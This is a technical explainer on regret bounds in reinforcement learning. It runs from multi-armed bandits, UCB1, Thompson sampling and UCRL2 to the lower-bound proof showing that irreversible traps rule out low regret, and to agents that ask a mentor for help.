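# Regret theory for agents that ask a mentor for help

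## Regret, traps and mentors: the basic terms

In machine learning theory, regret is how much less reward a learner receives while learning than some better policy would have received. Researchers use it to judge algorithms that have to act and learn at the same time. Most algorithms with low regret try every option often enough to find out which gives the most reward, but this method fails when a single mistake does permanent damage. Since 2019, a small body of theory has developed for agents that can instead ask a mentor (a person, or a program that people already trust) what to do. It concerns how low the agent can keep its regret and how few questions it needs to ask.

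### Two buttons

An agent stands in front of two unmarked buttons. One leads to a place where every later step brings a reward of 1, and the other to a place where every later step brings 0. The agent can't leave either place, and nothing it does there changes the reward. A mentor who knows which button is which stands beside the agent.

Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) uses this example, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent is in one of two worlds and cannot tell which from what it observes.

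| | World L | World R |
|---|---|---|
| Press left | Heaven: 1 at every later step | Hell: 0 at every later step |
| Press right | Hell: 0 at every later step | Heaven: 1 at every later step |

The press itself pays nothing in either world, so rewards begin at the second step.

A *state* is the agent's situation at one step, and here there are three: Start, Heaven and Hell. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as pressing left. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state or, in more general versions, for each history of events. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, a reward for each state and action, and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Both worlds in the table are MDPs in which every probability is 0 or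 1.

The models in this literature vary in generality. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes finitely many states. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues allow infinitely many, reasoning that a real agent will probably never meet exactly the same situation twice. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the Markov restriction and lets each new observation depend on the whole history.

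### Horizon, discounting and regret

The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps over which the agent's performance counts. For a given reference policy,

regret = E[total reward of the reference policy over T steps] − E[total reward of the agent over T steps],

where E stands for the expected value, an average over any randomness in the environment and in the agent's own choices. Take T = 10,000 and let the mentor be the reference. The mentor presses the good button and collects 9,999. An agent that presses the bad one collects nothing, so its regret is 9,999. An agent that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of 4,999.5. Every step counts, including the ones the agent spends finding things out, and an agent that works out the correct policy after it has arrived in Hell gets no credit for it.

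Some papers assume no last step and multiply a reward that arrives n steps from now by γⁿ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. This sum plays the role of T and is usually called the effective horizon. It is a rule of thumb and not a cut-off, since at γ = 0.99 about 37% of the weight lies beyond the first 100 steps. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines the horizon more exactly, as the number of steps after which the agent can gain or lose at most a chosen fraction of the total. For a fraction of 1% and γ = 0.99, this is about 460 steps.

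Kosoy, like Ebtekar and Cohen, also multiplies the discounted sum by 1−γ, which keeps it between 0 and 1. This can mislead readers comparing papers. In the two-button world, the wrong press has a normalised regret of exactly γ, which looks tiny beside 9,999, but dividing it by 1−γ at γ = 0.9999 gives 9,999 again. A normalised regret that falls to zero as γ approaches 1 therefore corresponds to an average regret per step that falls to zero as T grows.

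### Traps and mentors

Kosoy defines a *trap* as a state which, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to the horizon, whatever the agent does next. Hell is a trap, but Heaven is not, because an agent there loses no reward even though it can't leave. A state that gives a reward of 0.9 per step forever, when the agent could have had 1, is also a trap, since it adds about 1,000 to regret over 10,000 steps and about 100,000 over a million. Pressing a button that leads through 50 steps of empty corridor and then into Heaven is an ordinary mistake, because it adds only 50 to regret at any longer horizon. *Catastrophe* is a looser term for an error that no later behaviour can repair, such as a car crash.

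Much of the older theory assumes there are no traps. An MDP is *communicating* if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from each state to the other. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) expresses this assumption as a finite *diameter*. The diameter is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, maximized over all pairs of states. The two-button worlds have an infinite diameter because no policy leads from Hell to Heaven. MDPs in the general class, where some states may be unreachable from others, are called *multichain*.

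A *query* is one request to the mentor. In the example, the agent queries at Start, the mentor picks the good button, and the agent ends up in Heaven. Papers differ in their terms and in how queries work. Kosoy calls the mentor an "advisor" and the query "delegation". The agent chooses a special action, the advisor acts in its place, and the agent sees both what the advisor did and which state followed. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, also treat the query as a special action, but their agent sees only the mentor's choice and never a payoff. Ebtekar and Cohen allow several mentors, any of whom may take over for a long run of steps. In all these models, the agent finds out what the mentor does in the current situation but cannot ask about a situation it has not yet reached.

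### How regret grows

Theorems about regret usually give a rate of growth. Regret of O(√T) is at most some constant times √T once T is large enough. Regret is o(T), or *sublinear*, if regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows. An algorithm that guarantees sublinear regret is called a "no-regret" algorithm, although its total regret may grow without limit. The notation Õ means the same as O but leaves out logarithmic factors.

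| Total regret | At T = 10,000 | Per step | At T = 1,000,000 | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| √T · ln T | 921 | 0.09 | 13,816 | 0.014 |
| T^0.9 | 3,981 | 0.40 | 251,189 | 0.25 |
| T/2 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 500,000 | 0.50 |

The top two rows are both Õ(√T), although they differ by a factor of nine at T = 10,000. Plaut and colleagues present the same result both ways in their 2025 paper, writing out log T in the main theorem and using Õ in the conclusion. The T^0.9 row is also sublinear, but only barely, since a horizon a hundred times longer reduces the loss per step only from 0.40 to 0.25. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their own bound is also barely sublinear when the states have many dimensions.

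Constants matter as well, because a sublinear bound may be too large to be useful at the horizon a designer cares about. *REGAL* (2012) cites a bound of Õ(D·S·√(A·T)) by Auer and colleagues for communicating MDPs with diameter D, S states and A actions. With D = 10, S = 5, A = 2 and T = 10,000 steps, the expression is about 7,070 before any constant or logarithm, which is most of the available reward. At 100 million steps, it is 0.007 per step.

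When regret measures the chance of disaster, sublinear growth is too weak a goal, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell aim for *subconstant* regret, a total that goes to zero as T grows. For example, regret of 1/√T would be 0.01 at T = 10,000 and 0.001 at T = 1,000,000. These values compare separate runs of different lengths. Damage is not undone as a run goes on, but a designer who knows that a run will be long can make the agent more cautious from its first step.

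### Three choices behind a regret bound

Two papers can both prove sublinear regret and mean quite different things by it.

Definitions of regret may differ in the reference policy. Kosoy compares the agent with the optimal policy. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare it with the mentor, who need not be optimal, and Ebtekar and Cohen compare it with the best of several mentors. Suppose that the mentor distrusts both buttons and always takes a side door to a place that gives a reward of 0.8 per step forever. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that copies this mentor has no regret relative to the mentor and a regret of about 2,000 relative to the optimal policy. Comparing the agent with the optimal policy is more demanding, and Kosoy needs stronger assumptions about the advisor to do it. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small probability of taking the best long-run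 action in every state. The mentor in the example fails the first condition, because the place behind the side door is a trap.

A less visible difference, and for irreversible mistakes probably the most important one, is whose states the comparison follows. Plaut and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, run the mentor and the agent separately from the same start. The mentor reaches Heaven, the agent reaches Hell, and the difference between their totals is the regret. The alternative is to stay on the agent's own path and compare it at each step with what the reference policy would do from there. In Hell no policy gets more than 0, so from the second step on the agent has a perfect record. One wrong press then costs very different amounts:

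| Comparison | Cost of one wrong press, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Separate runs, total reward | 9,999 |
| Agent's own states, reward at each step | 0 |
| Agent's own states, discounted future value at each step (γ = 0.99) | 0.99 |
| Agent's own states, number of wrong choices | 1 |

Hutter defends the last of these in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, arguing that it is fairer not to blame an agent too much for a single wrong decision when it had too little information to make the right one. That seems a reasonable way to judge the learner, but it doesn't help the people affected by the outcome. Lattimore and Hutter concede that an agent which enters an inescapable hell counts as optimal under their definition, and they regard this as unavoidable when learning in environments of this kind. Ebtekar and Cohen compare future values along the agent's own history, as in the third row, but square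 the gaps before adding them up. They deal with danger in a separate safety theorem.

Measuring regret along the agent's own states is not always lenient. In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's score is the product of these payoffs. If arriving in Hell is the catastrophe, the wrong press has a payoff of 0, so the agent scores 0 while the mentor scores 1.

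The remaining choice is whether a guarantee should hold for every environment in some set or on average over a *prior*, a list of candidate environments with a probability for each. Suppose World L and World R each have probability one half. An agent that always presses left has regret 0 in World L and 9,999 in World R, so its average regret is 4,999.5. The coin-tosser has the same average, but its regret is 4,999.5 in both worlds. If the designer instead gives World L probability 99.99%, the average regret of always pressing left falls to about 1, but the agent still loses everything in World R. Kosoy proves an average bound over N equally likely hypotheses and points out that it implies a bound for each hypothesis that is N times larger. That increase is tolerable with two hypotheses, but with a thousand, an average normalised regret of 0.001 is compatible with total loss in one of them.

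### The two demands on an agent that asks

Without help, no agent can guarantee low regret in both worlds. For an agent with a mentor, Plaut and colleagues set two conditions in the 2025 paper: regret and the number of queries should both be o(T), so that the agent needs its mentor less and less often. Either condition is easy to meet without the other. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that always asks copies the mentor and has zero regret relative to the mentor, but it makes 10,000 queries. An agent that never asks makes no queries, but its expected regret is at least 4,999.5 in at least one of the two worlds. The two conditions stay separate because it is unclear how to weigh reward against the mentor's time.

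Always asking the mentor is a safe fallback only if regret is measured against the mentor's own policy. Kosoy gives the example of a choice among several harmless actions with different rewards. A mentor who picks among them at random meets the theorem's conditions. If there are two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, an agent that always defers to this mentor collects about 5,000 in 10,000 steps. The optimal policy collects 10,000, so the agent's regret is about 5,000.

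With two buttons and a mentor who knows what they do, the agent can meet both demands by asking once at Start, which gives zero regret and a query rate of 0.0001. The example is easy because only one decision matters and the agent makes it only once. If every step brought a new pair of unmarked buttons, unrelated to the earlier ones, the agent would have to ask every time or gamble. To ask less often, it needs a reason to apply what it learned in one situation to another. Kosoy provides one by assuming a finite list of possible environments, which the agent narrows down as it goes. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in a state close to it.

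## Learning by trying everything: bandits and recoverable environments, 1933–2017

If the agent in front of the two buttons received its reward at once and then returned to Start, it would not need a mentor. It could press one button, see the reward, and lose at most 1. Statisticians call such repeated choices *bandit problems*, after "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. Work on them showed that a learner can find the best option by trial and error while losing very little reward, and later authors extended the method to MDPs, where an action can change what the learner can do next.

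### Slot machines and patients

A bandit problem has K *arms*. Each pull of arm i gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with an unknown mean μᵢ, and no pull affects any other. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) credits Thompson with the first paper on the subject, in 1933, and Robbins with this formulation, in 1952. Thompson had clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must treat each new patient while still learning which treatment works. A patient who gets the worse treatment may never recover from it. In the model this is one lost reward, because the next patient arrives with the same treatments still available.

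Let Δᵢ be the gap between the best arm's mean and the mean of arm i. Every pull of arm i costs Δᵢ on average, so

regret = Σ Δᵢ · E[number of pulls of arm i in T steps],

and anyone who wants to bound the regret only has to count the pulls of the inferior arms.

Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and T = 100,000. Always pulling the better arm yields 60,000 on average. Choosing at random yields 55,000, a regret of 5,000. A learner that tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average can do even worse. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the worse arm gives a reward on its first pull and the better arm doesn't. The better arm's average then stays at 0 while the worse arm's stays above 0, so the learner never tries the better arm again. It loses about 10,000 in such a run, which adds about 2,000 to its expected regret.

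A learner can avoid getting stuck by pulling a random arm 10% of the time. But half of those random pulls go to the worse arm, which adds an average of 0.005 to regret at each step, so regret still grows in proportion to T. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that regret grows only logarithmically if the rate of random pulls falls like 1/t, where t is the current step. This method requires the designer to know in advance a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next best.

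### UCB1

The same paper introduced UCB1, an algorithm which needs no such knowledge. (The letters stand for "upper confidence bound".) It follows a principle known as *optimism in the face of uncertainty*: consider every environment that is consistent with the data so far, pick the most favourable of them, and do what would be best there. In a bandit problem this comes down to one number for each arm,

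index of arm i = average reward of arm i so far + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of times the learner has pulled arm i. UCB1 pulls every arm once and after that always pulls the arm with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for ignorance. Suppose that after 1,000 steps the learner has pulled the worse arm 100 times, with an average of 0.5, and the better arm 900 times, with an average of 0.6. The indices are 0.5 + 0.37 = 0.87 and 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72, so UCB1 pulls the worse arm again. Each such pull shrinks that arm's bonus, while the logarithm in the numerator slowly raises the bonus of any arm left alone. UCB1 therefore never gives up on an arm entirely, but it returns to the bad ones less and less often.

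The short proof starts from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, by which the average of s independent rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds its true mean by c or more with probability at most exp(−2sc²). The same bound holds for falling short by c or more. If c is the UCB1 bonus √(2 ln t / s), the exponent is −4 ln t, so the probability is at most t⁻⁴.

Now suppose that UCB1 pulls an inferior arm i at step t. At least one of the following must be true:

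- The best arm's average is so far below its mean that even its index is too low.
- Arm i's average is above its mean by at least its bonus.
- Arm i's bonus is still more than half of Δᵢ.

If all three were false, the best arm's index would exceed its true mean, μᵢ + Δᵢ. That mean would be at least μᵢ plus two bonuses, which would exceed arm i's index (its average plus one bonus), so UCB1 would not have chosen arm i.

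The first two events are accidents of sampling, each with probability at most t⁻⁴ for given numbers of pulls. Since those numbers are themselves random, the proof adds up the probabilities over all combinations, of which there are at most t². This leaves 2t⁻² for step t, and the sum over all steps is at most π²/3, or about 3.3. The third event stops being possible once arm i has had 8 ln T / Δᵢ² pulls. The expected number of pulls of arm i is therefore at most 8 ln T / Δᵢ² + 1 + π²/3. Multiplying by Δᵢ and adding up the inferior arms gives

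regret ≤ Σ 8 ln T / Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ.

In the example, ln T is about 11.5 and the gap Δ is 0.1. UCB1 pulls the worse arm at most about 9,200 times on average, so its regret is at most about 920. Smaller gaps lead to more regret because the number of pulls needed to detect a gap grows like 1/Δ², while the regret from each pull shrinks only in proportion to Δ.

The bound holds for every T, but it is of little use for runs shorter than about 15,400 steps, where it is higher than the regret of choosing at random. It also limits only the average regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi cite work by Audibert and others which found that UCB's regret usually stays near its expected value, but that the probability of a regret proportional to T falls only as a power of T. The theorem is therefore less reassuring than its logarithmic bound suggests for a designer who cares about the worst run in a thousand.

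Auer and colleagues also ran their algorithms for 100,000 pulls on seven sets of arms, averaging over 100 runs. A variant of UCB1 that adjusts the bonus to the observed variance of each arm did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of these tests, though they could not prove a bound for it. Random exploration at a decreasing rate did best in most cases when they tuned it for the particular arms, but its performance deteriorated quickly without that tuning.

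### How much exploration is unavoidable

Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that logarithmic regret is the best anyone can hope for. Their result covers every algorithm that does reasonably well on all bandit problems of a given type, meaning that its expected number of pulls of any inferior arm grows more slowly than every power of T. Without this condition the theorem would be false, since "always pull the second arm" has zero regret whenever the second arm happens to be the best. For arms that pay 0 or 1, the regret of any qualifying algorithm, divided by ln T, is in the long run at least

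Σ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q))

and μ* is the mean of the best arm. The quantity kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one pull gives, on average, that an arm's probability is p and not q. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.0204, so the learner needs about 11.5 / 0.0204, or 564, pulls of the worse arm at T = 100,000. At 0.1 each, they cost about 56. This is a rate for very large T and not a strict minimum at 100,000 steps.

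Like many proofs about regret, the argument compares two worlds. In the real world, the second arm gives a reward with probability 0.5. In an imagined world, it gives a reward with probability slightly above 0.6 and is the better choice. An algorithm that pulls the second arm fewer than about ln T / kl times usually produces data that are less than T times as likely in the real world as in the imagined one. If this happened often in the real world, it would also happen in the imagined world with probability noticeably larger than 1/T. The second arm is best in the imagined world, so pulling it this rarely over T steps loses an amount proportional to T. The expected number of bad pulls in that world would then grow like a power of T, which would violate the condition.

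| | T = 100,000 | T = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 10% random pulls, cost of those pulls alone | 500 | 50,000 |
| UCB1, upper bound | 921 | 1,290 |
| Lai–Robbins rate | 56 | 79 |

Making the run a hundred times longer raises UCB1's bound by only 40%. The remaining factor of 16 between UCB1 and the Lai–Robbins rate comes mostly from the analysis and the large bonus. Auer and colleagues give a second algorithm whose leading constant can be brought arbitrarily close to a sixteenth of UCB1's, but another constant grows without limit as this happens. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that a later variant, KL-UCB, reaches the Lai–Robbins constant for arms whose rewards are 0 or 1.

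These results hold the gap Δ fixed while T grows. If an adversary may choose the gap after seeing T, regret can be much larger. An arm can't add more than TΔ to regret, however often the learner pulls it. When T = 100,000, this limit equals UCB1's limit of 8 ln T / Δ at a gap of about 0.03. UCB1's guarantee for two arms is weakest at that gap, where it limits regret to about 3,000.

No algorithm can guarantee worst-case regret below the order of √(KT). Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved this lower bound in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state it as √(KT)/20. Suppose every arm gives a reward with probability 1/2 except one, which gives it with probability 1/2 + √(K/T). Some arm is pulled at most T/K times, and the average of T/K coin tosses is typically off by about √(K/T), so the learner can't reliably tell whether that arm is the better one.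 If it is, the learner loses √(K/T) per step on a large share of the T steps, for a total on the order of √(KT). With two arms and 100,000 steps, the better arm's advantage is 0.0045 and √(KT) is 447. An algorithm called MOSS attains this rate up to a constant, which essentially settles the worst-case rate for bandits.

Rates of this order are possible even without assuming fixed probabilities. In the "rigged casino" that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe, the owner sets every payout at will, yet a randomised algorithm named Exp3 keeps its regret against the best single arm below √(2KT ln K), or 527 in the example. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds if the owner reacts to the player. Suppose the player tries the left machine first, and the owner responds by setting all payouts to zero forever. The player's regret is then at most 1, because it is measured against the payouts the owner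 actually set, which were zero for every machine from the second step on. An agent in Hell likewise has little regret if it is compared only with what others could do in Hell.

### Thompson's method

Thompson's algorithm chooses arms by random sampling instead of optimism. The learner starts with a prior over each arm's probability of paying, updates it after every pull, draws one value at random from each arm's updated distribution (its *posterior*), and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Researchers call this *Thompson sampling* or *posterior sampling*. The probability that the learner pulls an arm equals the probability that the arm is the best, given what the learner has seen.

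Suppose one arm has paid 6 times out of 10, a second is untried, and Thompson sampling started by treating every payout probability as equally likely for each arm. It picks the untried arm with probability 5/12, or about 42%. If that arm fails ten times in a row, the probability of picking it again falls to about 0.2%.

The method drew little attention until experiments around 2011 showed that it performed very well. The first logarithmic regret bound for it dates from 2012. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, the method achieves essentially the same regret as UCB.

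### When actions have consequences: UCRL2

In an MDP, an action affects where the agent goes next as well as its immediate reward. It can leave the agent several steps from the good rewards, or move it towards something much better that it has not yet seen. RiverSwim, a standard test problem, has six states in a row. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds, and the left end gives a small reward. Swimming right often fails, but the right end gives a much larger reward. An agent that explores by taking occasional random actions will rarely reach the right end.

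Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended optimism to such problems with an algorithm called UCRL2. It knows the S states and the A actions but not the rewards or the transition probabilities, and it works in rounds:

1. From its records, it computes the average reward of each action in each state and the frequency of each next state.
2. It considers every MDP that is close enough to these estimates to be plausible. After N tries of an action, it allows an error in the transition probabilities of √(14·S·ln(2At/δ)/N), where δ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. A similar margin applies to the reward.
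3. Among all plausible MDPs and all policies, it finds a pair with nearly the highest long-run average reward.
4. It follows that policy until the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled, and then starts a new round.

Step 3 can be done with a simple rule, even though there are infinitely many models to search. For each action, the algorithm shifts as much probability as the margin allows to the state it currently rates highest, taking it from the states it rates lowest. If the data show two next states equally often and the margin is 0.2, the optimistic model has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For an action the agent has never tried, the margin is so wide that the model can give the highest-rated state a probability of 1. The policy changes rarely because of the doubling rule. With 5 states and 2 actions, it changes at most about 263 times in 100 million steps.

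Regret here is T·ρ* minus the reward the agent collects over T steps, where ρ* is the best long-run average reward per step. The optimal policy is judged on the states it would visit itself. An earlier definition by Strehl and Littman used discounted rewards and the states the learner visits. Jaksch and colleagues point out that, with a discount factor of 0, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward would have no regret under that earlier definition, even though it might never reach the states with good rewards.

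Their bound depends on the diameter, the longest expected trip between two states. In symbols,

D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of min over policies π of E[steps to get from s to s′ under π].

Assuming that D is finite, and so that the MDP is communicating, was milder than the assumption of some earlier authors, who had required *every* policy to reach every state eventually. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

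34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

The proof resembles the one for UCB1. With high probability the true MDP is among the plausible ones, so the average reward the optimistic model predicts is at least about as high as ρ*. Regret in a round is then no more than how much the model overestimates the policy's average reward. Most of this overestimate comes from errors in the model's transition probabilities, and its size is the error in those probabilities multiplied by how much the states differ in value.

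The diameter limits those differences. An agent in state s′ can reach state s″ in D steps on average and carry on from there, missing at most D rewards on the way, so starting from s″ is worth at most D more reward than starting from s′. Each step therefore adds at most about D·√(S/N) to the regret, ignoring logarithms. Summing 1/√N over all visits to all states and actions gives the order of √(SAT), so the total regret is at most on the order of D·S·√(AT).

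Jaksch and colleagues also show that, given at least 10 states, at least 10 actions and a large enough diameter, every algorithm has regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT) on some MDP. Their hard case has a state without reward from which every action escapes with the same small probability, except one whose probability is slightly higher. Finding this action is a bandit problem in which each escape is worth many steps of reward. The upper and lower bounds both grow with √T and √A but differ by a factor of √(DS). In 2010, Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound had the correct dependence on both S and D. They also derive a logarithmic upper bound, proportional to D²S²A·ln T divided by the gap between the best and second-best policies' average rewards.

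The bound's constants are large. For the earlier example with D = 10, S = 5 and A = 2, the full bound at 100 million steps, with δ = 0.01, is about 115 million, more than the total reward available. The bound falls below T at roughly 135 million steps, and at 10 billion it is still 0.13 per step. UCRL2 typically does far better than this, as RiverSwim shows, so the theorem is best read as describing how regret grows with D, S, A and T.

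### Posterior sampling and resets

Thompson's method also carries over to MDPs. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analysed an algorithm that Strens had proposed as a heuristic in 2000. The agent has a prior over MDPs and acts in *episodes* of τ steps, each starting afresh. Before each episode it draws one MDP from its posterior, works out the best policy for that MDP, and follows that policy until the episode ends. The algorithm needs no confidence margins and solves one MDP at a time, whereas UCRL2 has to search a whole set of them.

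The expected regret is of order τ·S·√(A·T·log(SAT)), and the central step of the proof is short. The agent draws the sampled MDP from its posterior over the true one, so given everything it has observed, the two have the same distribution and the same optimal reward on average. The expected regret of an episode therefore equals the expected difference between what the policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one. This difference shrinks as data come in, because the agent knows the sampled MDP and observes the results in the true one. UCRL2 uses optimism for the same step, ensuring that the model's predicted reward is not below the true optimum.

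This bound holds on average over the prior. Osband and colleagues note that most of the literature instead bounds regret in the worst MDP. They show that within any set of MDPs with positive prior probability, regret still grows more slowly than T^α for every α > 1/2, but the constant grows as that probability shrinks. Kosoy's later algorithm for agents with an advisor also builds on posterior sampling.

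In simulations of RiverSwim over 10,000 steps, posterior sampling averaged a regret of 69 with a reset every 20 steps and 106 without resets, compared with 1,260 and 3,640 for UCRL2. Osband and colleagues attribute the difference to UCRL2 setting its margins separately for each state and action, which lets its model be wrong in the agent's favour for all of them at once. RiverSwim is a small problem, but posterior sampling also did better on randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions.

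Their bound contains the episode length τ where UCRL2's has the diameter D. A mistake can spoil at most the rest of the episode, because the agent then returns to the start whatever it did. They add that simple changes to UCRL2 would give it a bound of the same form. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, returned to optimism in this episodic setting and bounded regret in each MDP separately, without averaging over a prior. Their exploration bonus depends on how much the value of the next state has varied in the data, so an action with predictable results gets a smaller bonus. This lowers the regret bound considerably because the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and τ, which limits the sum of these variances over the episode. A bonus that assumed every step could change the outcome by τ would count the same uncertainty many times.

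Resets greatly reduce regret in the two-button world. Suppose the agent returns to Start every 100 steps, for 100 episodes and 10,000 steps in all. If the two worlds are equally likely, posterior sampling presses the wrong button in the first episode with probability one half, and the agent is then stuck in Hell for 99 steps, until the reset. The first press reveals which button is correct, so the expected regret is 49.5 however many episodes follow. Without resets it is 4,999.5, because a wrong first press leaves the agent in Hell permanently.

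Osband and colleagues write that most practical problems in reinforcement learning can be mapped to repeated episodes. This is true of board games and anything that runs in a simulator. It is much less convincing for a robot that can break, or for a car on a public road, where a crash can't be undone to start a new episode.

### When the way back gets longer

In all of these results, a single mistake loses a limited amount of reward: at most 1 in a bandit problem, at most τ in an episodic problem, and about D in a communicating MDP. Because these losses are limited, the learner can try everything. Optimism encourages this by treating an untried action as being as good as the data permit.

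A two-state MDP shows what happens as mistakes become harder to undo. The good state pays 1 per step and the bad state pays 0. In the good state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the bad state. In the bad state, both actions lead back with probability p at each step. Returning takes 1/p steps on average, so D = 1/p. (In a larger MDP with such a bad state, D is at least 1/p.) The table uses a horizon of a million steps and omits the constant and the logarithm in UCRL2's bound.

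| Chance p of leaving the bad state | Expected loss from one early mistake | D·S·√(A·T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 28,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 283,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2.8 million |
| 0.000001 | 632,000 | 2.8 billion |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | infinite |

Regret can't exceed a million here, so the bound is vacuous from the third row on. In that row, a mistake still loses only a thousandth of the total reward, and a longer run would make the bound informative. The bound falls below T once T is greater than 8/p², which is 8 million steps for p = 0.001 and 8 trillion for p = 0.000001. When p is 0, the bad state is a trap and the bound is vacuous for every T.

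Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds become vacuous when some states are unreachable. They add that UCRL2 then fails to find the optimal policy, because it keeps assuming that an unvisited state gives the maximum reward and can be reached from every other state with some very small probability. In the two-button world, an agent running UCRL2 that has pressed the wrong button would stay in Hell and keep trying actions in case one led to Heaven.

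Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL algorithm can handle unreachable states if the designer supplies an upper limit on how much the states differ in value under the optimal policy. This helps when the agent can never enter the unreachable state. But when the agent can enter a state and never leave, as with Hell, the difference in value between that state and the ones outside it grows with the horizon, so no fixed limit holds. Proving that every algorithm must fail in such an environment requires a separate lower bound on regret, because an infinite upper bound doesn't rule out a better algorithm.

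## Why traps rule out low regret, 2005–2021

The two-button world gives a lower bound on regret for every algorithm, and the proof takes only a few lines. Hutter gave the proof for deterministic agents in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, for the general statement that traps make worst-case regret grow in proportion to the horizon.

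### The proof with two mirrored worlds

Let q be the probability that the agent presses left at the first step. The agent has seen nothing yet, so q is the same number in World L, where left leads to Heaven, and in World R, where it leads to Hell. A wrong press loses T − 1. Therefore

regret in World L = (1 − q)(T − 1) and regret in World R = q(T − 1).

The two regrets add up to T − 1 for any q, so at least one is (T − 1)/2 or more. With T = 10,000, an agent that presses left with probability 0.9 has a regret of about 1,000 in World L and about 8,999 in World R.

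This argument holds however much memory and computing power the agent has, even if it knows T and has a full description of both worlds. The agent lacks only one bit of information, which world it is in, and can get it only by pressing a button. The worst-case loss grows with the number of buttons. If one of ten buttons leads to Heaven and the others to Hell, there are ten possible worlds, and the agent's chances of pressing the right button in each of them add up to 1. In at least one world that chance is at most a tenth, so the agent loses at least nine tenths of the reward there.

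Kosoy uses a slightly different pair of worlds. In the first, the agent starts in a good state and receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it repeats one action, while the other action moves it permanently to a state where the reward is 0. The second world swaps the two actions. This is closer to a machine that works well until someone misuses it. The agent now has a choice at every step, but after a correct first action it knows which world it is in, so all the unavoidable regret again comes from the first choice.

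### Adding a safe button

Letting the agent delay its choice doesn't make low regret possible. Suppose a third button gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent at Start, so it can wait as long as it likes before pressing left or right. If it waits k steps and then presses left or right, it collects k/2 + (T − k − 1) in one world and k/2 in the other, for a total of T − 1 whatever k is. If it never presses either, it collects T/2 in each world, for a total of T. The best policy for each world collects T − 1, so the agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to at least T − 2. One of them is therefore at least T/2 − 1, or 4,999 at T = 10,000. Randomising doesn't help, because the third button gives the same reward in both worlds, so pressing it gives the agent no information about which world it is in.

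Pressing the safe button forever gives about the same worst-case regret as tossing a coin, but it keeps the agent out of Hell. This is a reason not to treat worst-case regret as a complete measure of safety. Raising the safe button's reward lowers regret, but regret still grows linearly as long as that reward is below 1.

### What gets round the proof

The argument fails if the agent can learn something before it commits. Suppose each press of the safe button also shows a hint that names the right button with probability 0.6. The agent presses it n times and follows the majority. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−0.02n), which is about 1 in 10,000 for n = 461. Waiting adds about 230 to regret and the remaining risk adds about 1, so regret is around 232 at T = 10,000 and grows only logarithmically with T. Irreversibility therefore doesn't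 rule out low regret if the agent can safely gather enough evidence beforehand.

The proof concerns only guarantees that hold in every world of the set, so it also does not rule out low regret for an agent with a good prior. But the guarantee then depends entirely on the prior, and an agent that falls into a trap has no opportunity to correct a bad one.

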